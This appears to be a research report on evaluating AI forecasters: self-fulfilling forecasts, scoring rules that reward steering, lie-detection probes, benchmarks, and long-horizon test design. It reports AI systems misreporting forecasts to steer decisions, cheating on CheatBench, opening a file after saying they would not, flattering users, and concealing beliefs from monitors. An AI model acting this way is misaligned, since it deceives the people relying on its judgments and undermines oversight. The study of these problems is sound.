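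A forecaster can honestly predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, but readers may need to know what will happen once the forecast is published. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 30 per cent without a published forecast. A system asked for that chance honestly answers 30, and publishing the answer raises the chance to 45. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same problem when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the predictions. When investors saw them, a company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8, so the published prediction of 6 was wrong.

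Long horizons make this remedy much harder to use. A thirty-year forecast would have to stay hidden for thirty years, and nobody could ask another such system the same question in the meantime. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) raises the more basic objection that people consult a forecaster because they want its answer to affect what they do. It proposes reporting a set of values instead of a single number, so that the forecaster cannot simply pick whichever self-fulfilling answer suits it.

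Officials can instead ask for a separate forecast for each action they might take. If the forecast affects the outcome only through their choice of action, each question has one correct answer. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example of an epidemic in which a forecast above 50 per cent leads to social distancing, which prevents the outbreak. No single forecast can be right, but the pair "100 per cent without distancing, 0 per cent with it" is correct whatever the officials decide.

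Proper scores can still reward lying about these conditional forecasts. In an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm, policy A has a 50 per cent chance of success and policy B has 25 per cent, and officials choose the policy with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, they choose A and its expected Brier score is 0.25. If it reports 20 per cent for A and 25 per cent for B, they choose B, so the false forecast for A is never tested. The forecaster's expected score improves to 0.1875 because B's outcome is easier to predict.

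Boeken and colleagues propose two fixes. Officials can reward the forecaster mainly for how well the chosen policy turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy, but then they have to put a value on every outcome. They can also estimate the penalty for unpredictability and subtract it, so that the forecaster no longer gains by steering them towards B. This second fix requires at least two outcomes for each policy they try, so it cannot help with a single decision whose results arrive in 2056.

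Hudson solves this by using two forecasters and giving each its own score minus its rival's. An easier question improves both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by steering the officials towards it. Suppose the officials believe whichever forecast is more favourable to a policy. If one forecaster reports 20 per cent for A and the other honestly reports 50, the officials still choose A, and the first forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.09 worse than the second's. If both lie, either can gain by reporting honestly instead.

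Hudson proved that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of direct competition can ensure both honest forecasts and the best choice of action. But the proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. The experiments used small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Competitive training kept networks from learning to steer and largely removed this behavior from networks that had already learned it.

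*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing the incentive by training a predictor only to explain a fixed set of data, so that no reward depends on what happened after someone used a prediction. This rules out training a model on outcomes that its own published forecasts influenced. The data would also distinguish "someone claimed x" from "x is true", so that the model treats people's goals and opinions as facts to explain instead of imitating them.

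One paper proves that, under its assumptions, training a predictor without using the consequences of its forecasts as a signal is unlikely to make it dangerous. The model would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards that. The proof does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, or people who misuse honest forecasts. The paper also specifies what the data labelling must achieve, but does not supply a finished method. The argument is a good reason to keep consequences out of the training signal, but it is not yet evidence about any working system.

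### Contests reward exaggeration

Trying to win a contest is different from trying to get a good expected score. Suppose two forecasters compete on one event. The first believes the event has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and the second reports 90 per cent. If the first reports 80 per cent, it wins only if the event does not happen, which it considers 20 per cent likely. If it reports 95 per cent instead, it wins if the event happens, which it considers 80 per cent likely.

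The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, 2021). Contests do not always distort forecasts this badly. According to *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024), two contestants will be roughly truthful if each thinks it could win but is sufficiently uncertain about the result.

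AI developers run a similar contest when they test several models and keep the one with the best score. This selection favours exaggeration even without any strategy on the models' part, and rare events make the effect worse. Suppose each of 100 independent questions has a 0.1 per cent chance of resolving "yes". There is a 90 per cent chance that none will, and a model that answered 0 every time will then beat one that gave the true probabilities.

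Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Their alternative is a lottery. With n forecasters, the chance that forecaster i wins is:

1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average R of the others)

Here R is 1 minus the Brier score. Each forecaster's chance of winning now rises in proportion to its own proper score, so it has the best chance if it reports what it believes. In the example, the first forecaster gives itself a 50.5 per cent chance of winning if it reports 80 per cent and a 49.4 per cent chance if it reports 95 per cent.

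The drawback is that the better forecaster is only slightly more likely to win. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. The most accurate forecaster then becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows, provided that the events are independent. But the number needed can be very large. If every event has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 80 per cent while the other always says 90, the better one would need about 16,000 events for a 90 per cent chance of winning. Comparing total scores would take about 100, if both forecasters were honest. The lotteries also need a bounded score, which rules out the log score. When events are scarce, developers would do better to reward each model for its average score than for its rank.

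### Known answers and different audiences

A well-designed reward gives overseers a reason to expect honesty, but it doesn't prove that a forecaster is honest. Overseers can also check for dishonesty directly, without waiting for outcomes, by including questions whose answers they already know. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) includes only trivia questions that a model answered correctly under neutral instructions, so a wrong answer under pressure was probably a lie. Overseers could ask a forecaster about past events it demonstrably knows, or about probabilities they can calculate themselves.

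If a model gives no false answers to 300 such questions, overseers can be 95 per cent confident that it would lie on fewer than 1 per cent of similar ones. They cannot extend that figure to questions about 2056, especially if the model can tell which answers they can check.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested conduct in a similar way, by giving AI agents difficult tasks and planting opportunities to cheat. The average cheating score over ten kinds of task ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok 4.7. Agents that said they suspected their honesty was being tested did not cheat less often than others. This is mild evidence that such tests do not simply measure good behaviour adopted for the test, though an agent can suspect a test without saying so. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the planted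 opportunities.

One part of the benchmark applies to long-range forecasting. Phan and colleagues asked models for the probability of seven developments, such as a crewed Mars landing by 2040. They asked each question on its own, then with a line from a user who works in the field and expects the development, and then with a line from a user in the field who doubts it. They also asked for the probability that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years, with and without a statement that the user was about to invest in an AI company. Each model answered each version 100 times.

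The resulting score measures how far a model's average forecast moved towards the user's side, as a percentage of the distance available. For example, a shift of 25 per cent towards a sceptic would lower a forecast from 40 to 30 per cent. Nine models scored between 9 (GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1) and 35 (DeepSeek V4 Pro). On the seven developments, Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini moved only 1 to 7 per cent of the distance towards believers but 22 to 34 per cent towards sceptics. DeepSeek moved about half the distance in either direction.

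These figures do not show how common the fault is, because Phan and colleagues chose questions on which earlier tests had found movement in both directions. Some of the movement may be reasonable, since the opinion of someone who works in the field is evidence. *BASIL* (2025) separates reasonable movement from flattery by comparing a model's answers when it is given no opinion, a third party's opinion and the user's own. If the user's opinion moves the forecast further than the same opinion from someone else, flattery is the more likely explanation. Agreement with the user cannot explain the whole shift on the investment question, because in earlier tests models also lowered their estimates for users betting on a crash.

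A model that gives every audience the same false number would pass all these comparisons.

### Choices, recorded reasoning and internal states

A model's other behaviour may reveal a belief that differs from its forecast. If it reports a 1 per cent risk of flooding but consistently recommends evacuation, its actual estimate may be higher, or it may just be cautious. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) turns this idea into a statistical test. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the outcome, taking its choices into account as well should not improve anyone's prediction. The test needs cases with known outcomes, so overseers of a long-range forecaster would have to run it on other questions.

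*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred each model's belief from a large number of its responses and compared this with a single stated probability. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90 per cent of the inferred belief's predictive performance, but it was a much worse summary for weak models. This suggests that a good model's stated probability is usually informative when the model has no reason to mislead, but the result doesn't show what happens when the model has such a reason.

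Overseers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before answering. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version treated its user as a woman, choosing feminine word endings when translating into French. It wrote in its reasoning that the user was a woman, but when asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender. Another language model that read the reasoning detected such lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing would score 0.5.

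That accuracy is too low for judging individual forecasts. If the judge is right 82 per cent of the time about both lies and honest answers, and 5 per cent of forecasts are dishonest, only about 19 per cent of the forecasts it flags will be dishonest. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the figure is also inflated, because they selected models whose reasoning revealed what they believed. A model's reasoning also does not always match what it does. In one CheatBench task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step.

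A probe is a simple classifier that looks for signs of lying in the numerical activity inside a neural network, so it does not rely on what the model writes. An earlier study reported that one probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the study's code set the threshold for flagging an answer, and correcting it reduced the share of lies caught to 73.2 per cent.

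Cooney and colleagues then tested two probes and a third detector, which uses the probabilities a model gives to "yes" and "no" when answering follow-up questions. When instructions told models to lie, the median balanced accuracy of these three methods was between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models trained to lie, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Instructed lies were easier to detect in more capable models, but the researchers conclude that no current detector can support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

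Better detectors will be hard to validate because researchers can measure a detector's error rate only on models they know are lying, and they can know this only if the lie is visible in some other way. Their tests therefore leave out the lies that are hardest to find, which are the ones people want detectors for. The tests also used plain falsehoods, whereas a dishonest forecaster might believe that a disaster has a 3 per cent chance of happening and report 1 per cent. Even a detector that was reliable on plain falsehoods might miss that difference, which could matter enormously.

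## What would prospective testing of long-horizon AI judgments require?

No detector can yet reliably identify what a model believes, so the best evidence about an AI forecaster comes from forecasts fixed before the outcomes occur. Several organisations already collect such forecasts, but almost all the forecasts they have scored so far resolved within a year.

### Live benchmarks in late 2026

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark made up entirely of questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The organisers release a new set every two weeks. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and a program generates the other half from data series, such as the monthly number of protests in Niger. For each data question, forecasters give separate probabilities for up to eight dates, from 7 days to 10 years ahead.

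Three of those eight dates are more than a year away. A set with 250 questions of each type requires about 2,250 forecasts. A third of them, 750, are data forecasts with horizons of three, five or ten years, and none of these has resolved. The first round took place in July 2024, so the three-year forecasts will start to resolve in July 2027 and the ten-year ones in 2034.

On the forecasts that have resolved, the best AI systems are about as accurate as expert humans. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems on ForecastBench, where perfect foresight scores 100 and always saying 50 per cent scores 50. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, had announced in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*AI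 models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

But the superforecasters last took part in July 2024. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, they and the latest models have no questions in common, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which the institute warns becomes less reliable over time. The forecast horizons also differ. The leading AI entry in July, from the company Cassi AI, dated from 10 May, so only its 7-day and 30-day data forecasts had resolved, while the superforecasters' results included forecasts made a year ahead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to treating two-year-old human results as a measure of current human skill. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, but the objection is sound, and the institute planned a new round of human forecasts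 for autumn 2026.

FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by the forecasting website Metaculus, avoids this problem by giving humans and AI systems the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 AI forecasters on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, and the AI systems could not see those answers. A team of the ten best AI systems trailed the professionals by 1.25 points per question, down from 20.03 a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the latest gap at 0.26 points.

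Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant, but an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would require about 1,650 shared questions, given how much scores varied between questions in the spring. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

Other live benchmarks use even shorter horizons. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes FutureX, whose questions resolve within a week, and introduces Polymarket-Sim, whose questions resolve the next day.

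| Benchmark | Questions | Horizon | Forecasts beyond one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | 500 every two weeks | 7 days to 10 years | about a third, plus any long-running market questions |
| FutureEval (spring 2026) | 297 in the season | under five months | none |
| FutureX | drawn from many websites | up to a week | none |
| Polymarket-Sim | 30 a day | one day | none |

Short horizons suit developers, who want to know quickly whether a change has helped. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) goes further by returning to backtesting, partly because researchers cannot directly compare live results on different questions. ForecastBench is the most useful of these benchmarks for long-horizon judgments because its organisers are already storing forecasts for 2034 and beyond.

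### Questions and scores fixed in advance

Participants in CSEP, which tests earthquake forecasts, agree on the region, data and tests before an experiment begins. Questions for a language model should likewise specify in advance the event, the deadline and the source that will settle the answer. A twenty-year question also needs a substitute source, because agencies may close or change how they define their statistics. The rules for a long test should also specify which release of a statistic counts, since figures can be revised. ForecastBench resolves its data questions using the latest available figures, which may include later revisions.

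Automation makes it easier to write and resolve many questions, but it introduces errors. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96 per cent of their automatically written questions were clear and verifiable, and that their system resolved about 95 per cent correctly. At those rates, a set of 500 would contain about 20 defective questions and 25 wrong outcomes. If the wrong outcomes were random, events with a true probability of 10 per cent would appear to happen 14 per cent of the time, and a calibrated forecaster would seem to underestimate them. People would therefore need to check the resolutions, especially for unlikely events.

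A test that runs for decades also needs a fixed scoring formula, so that later questions cannot change the scores of earlier forecasts. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published score on ForecastBench's market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) traced the fall to the way the organisers convert raw scores into an index, which depends on the average difficulty of all resolved market questions. The newer questions were harder, but the superforecasters' underlying advantage over the market price had stayed the same.

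### Depositing the system

CSEP requires modellers to submit their code. For a language model with search tools, they would have to submit the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its standing instructions, the program that connects it to its tools, and the rule for combining repeated answers. Researchers often don't even describe all of these components. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of 12 benchmark papers, some of which did not describe the program around the model.

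Many forecasting systems also depend on other companies' products. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring FutureEval tournament, combines a news service, several search products and models from more than one supplier, according to its maker. Depositing its code would preserve only part of the system, because suppliers could change or withdraw their products. A long test would be easier to run with open-weight models, or with closed models whose developers agree to keep a fixed version available.

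A test also needs a rule for search results. CSEP gives every model the same earthquake catalogue up to midnight. Similarly, the organisers of an AI test could give every system the same search tool and save each page it returns. Anyone could then rerun the deposited model on the saved pages and check that it produces similar probabilities. They could also repeat the question while posing as a different user, or ask related questions to see whether the answers contradict one another. These checks are impossible if the archive contains only the original probability.

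### An independent operator and a simple rival

In most live benchmarks, developers run their own systems and submit the answers. ForecastBench limits the opportunity for human help by giving AI teams about 24 hours to answer a large set of questions. *Foresight Arena* (2026) uses a public blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, so nobody has to trust the organisers to preserve the forecasts.

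A blockchain can prove what someone forecast and when, but not which system produced the forecast or how many other versions the developer entered under different names. An independent operator who runs every entry from a public list can solve both problems. A company with a closed model will probably refuse to hand over its weights, but it could let the operator run a fixed version on the company's machines and publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.

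The operator should also run a simple reference model. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see a recent market price, so an obvious reference model is one that copies it. Dominus calculated that copying the price would have scored 70.9, better than three quarters of the leaderboard entries. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi AI 76.6. The organisers' baseline models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, so most of their apparent skill came from the price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of entries tested.

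Few twenty-year questions have a market price to compare AI forecasts against. The operator could instead use the base rate and a forecast of no change as baselines, and keep one small open-weight model running unchanged from the start. If every system's score improved one year, including the unchanged model's, the questions probably became easier.

### What to archive

Dominus could check ForecastBench's scores because its organisers publish their code, past leaderboards and hundreds of thousands of forecasts. But on 4 March 2026, they switched the leaderboard file from Brier scores, where lower is better, to an index where higher is better, without renaming the columns. Someone who opens the file in 2046 without the accompanying explanation could easily misread two decades of results.

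An archive for long-horizon tests would need to keep the questions, forecasts, saved pages and deposited systems, along with the scoring program and a record of every rule change. It should also keep entries that developers later withdraw. Otherwise, developers could remove their worst forecasters before the outcomes were known, and the remaining systems would look better than AI forecasters in general.

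### The tested model will be obsolete

Even a perfect archive would eventually document a system that nobody uses. Seismologists could run one version of ETAS for 11 years and still learn something about current methods, but AI developers replace their models within months. The results of a thirty-year test that began in 2026 would describe a model dozens of generations old.

The best reply is to score the method that produces the models. Each January, the operator could enter a developer's newest model, with the same instructions and search tool, and treat the series as one forecaster. Metaculus already does something similar over short horizons. It runs 65 of its own forecasters on different models, with a prompt that has changed little since 2024. If a developer's models had made well-calibrated five-year forecasts for a decade, its next model would deserve more trust than one from a developer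 with no record.

This works only if the method stays recognisably the same. A company may change its training data, rewards and model design within a few years while keeping the same brand name. Average results can also hide rapid change. FutureEval's gap fell from 20 points in 2025 to 1 point in 2026, so an average of the two would not describe either year.

Keeping old models running would directly test whether short-range forecasting skill carries over to longer horizons, which developers currently have to assume. Suppose an operator preserved twenty models and found that those with the best one-year forecasts also had the best five-year and ten-year forecasts. Assessors would then have a reason to use one-year results to choose between new models. The evidence would be weaker than evidence from twenty independent cases, because the models would share much of their training data and face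 the same events.

### No law links small events to large ones

The Gutenberg–Richter law connects the number of small earthquakes to the number of large ones. Nobody has found a comparable law that connects trade disputes to wars, or minor laboratory accidents to catastrophes. A forecaster that did well on thousands of small events by predicting that little would change could therefore fail on the events that matter most.

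Seismologists do not fully trust their law at the largest magnitudes either. The difference is one of degree, but it is large because the law has held over a wide range of earthquake sizes. For AI judgments, researchers would have to measure how well skill carries over from one kind of question to another.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?) than at ordinary ones. The institute's researchers now also use Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can restart a game from the same position many times and count how often each result follows, which nobody can do with history.

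The researchers are using the game to study conditional and causal forecasts, but it could also test long-horizon forecasts. A model could forecast both the next ten turns and the collapse of a civilisation two hundred turns later, and a thousand replays would give a good estimate of each true probability. Success in a game would not prove that a model can forecast real wars. But if short-range skill did not carry over to long-range forecasts even in a world with fixed rules, it would be hard to argue that it does in the real world.

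### The world changes, and forecasts can change it

Unlike the physics of earthquakes, the forces that drive social and technical events can change within a few years, and a good forecasting record may then become a poor guide. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, who had the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated it most. Alexander says that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year.

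A good forecasting record on AI may also become a poor guide to future accuracy. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people with good records on AI earned them when technical progress mattered most, and that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine what happens. Among the old predictions Nardo examines, the technical ones mostly held up, while most of the political and cultural ones did not.

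A test can reveal how forecasters cope with such changes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment where both AI experts and superforecasters badly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. A long-running test with new questions every year could measure how quickly each forecaster recovers from a surprise. The operator would have to report results separately by subject and year, because a lifetime average would hide the recovery. The paper also proposes tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, but acknowledges that extending these track records to long horizons is an unsolved problem.

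Unlike earthquake forecasts, AI forecasts can also influence the events they describe. Harford notes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and that powerful companies control the systems that now make them. An operator could measure this influence by publishing a random half of the forecasts, keeping the other half sealed, and comparing the event rates in the two halves. With 250 questions in each half and about 30 per cent resolving "yes", the comparison would probably detect an average shift in the event rate of about 12 percentage points. It could miss influence that made some events more likely and others less likely.

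### A register of 500 judgments

Suppose an independent operator registers 500 AI judgments on 1 January 2027. The operator first writes the questions without dates, such as whether a country's unemployment rate will be higher than it is now, then randomly assigns 100 questions to each of five horizons: one month, six months, one year, five years and twenty years. Because the assignment is random, any systematic difference in scores between the groups comes from the horizon rather than the choice of subjects.

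Suppose 30 per cent of the questions resolve "yes" at every horizon, and the reference model always predicts 30 per cent. The AI is perfectly calibrated and assigns a probability of 10 per cent to half of the questions and 50 per cent to the other half. Its expected Brier score is 0.17, compared with 0.21 for the reference model, so its true advantage is 0.04.

**After one year**, 300 questions have resolved. If the outcomes are independent, a typical 95 per cent interval for the AI's advantage runs from about 0.02 to 0.06, which is good evidence of skill. The operator can also check calibration. If the AI is well calibrated, between 8 and 22 of the 150 events it considered 10 per cent likely should have happened. If 30 happened, the true chance of such events was probably about 20 per cent. These results would justify relying on the model for similar questions up to a year ahead, though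 its developer may already have replaced it. The operator could check the twenty-year judgments only for consistency, or against other substitutes for the outcome.

After five years, 100 more questions have resolved. If the AI is as good at five years as at shorter horizons, the interval for its advantage on these questions runs from about 0.01 to 0.07. But if its true advantage at five years is only 0.02, half that at shorter horizons, comparing these questions with the 300 earlier ones would detect the decline only about a quarter of the time. Finding no significant decline would therefore be weak evidence that the AI's skill had held up at five years.

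The operator could collect more evidence by repeating the register every January with 500 new questions and the developer's newest model. The table shows how many outcomes would be available.

| Date | Horizons up to one year | Five years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| January 2032 | 1,500 | 100 | 0 |
| January 2047 | 6,000 | 1,600 | 100 |

By January 2035, 400 five-year outcomes would be available, enough to detect the halved advantage about 80 per cent of the time. The result would apply to the developer's method across several models, so it would help judge the next model only if the method had not changed much. Real tournaments also accumulate such evidence slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate, but after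 three years it could compare them on only 38 resolved questions.

After twenty years, the first 100 long-range judgments resolve in the same month, following the same two decades of history. A war, a financial crisis or a technological breakthrough could affect dozens of them at once. If the score differences had an average correlation of only 0.05 between questions, the 100 outcomes would provide about as much information as 17 independent ones. The interval for the AI's advantage would then run from about −0.04 to 0.12. Adding questions to the 2027 register would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would provide only as much information as 20 independent ones. Later registers would help slowly, because the periods ending in 2047 and 2048 share nineteen of their twenty years.

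The evidence about disasters would be weaker still. Suppose that 20 of the twenty-year questions concern unrelated disasters, and that the AI gave each a 1 per cent chance when the true chance was 5 per cent. There is a 36 per cent chance that none of them happens, in which case the likelihood ratio would favour the AI's mistaken forecast by 2.3 to 1. If one happens, the evidence would favour the true probability by the same ratio, and if two happen, by about 12 to 1.
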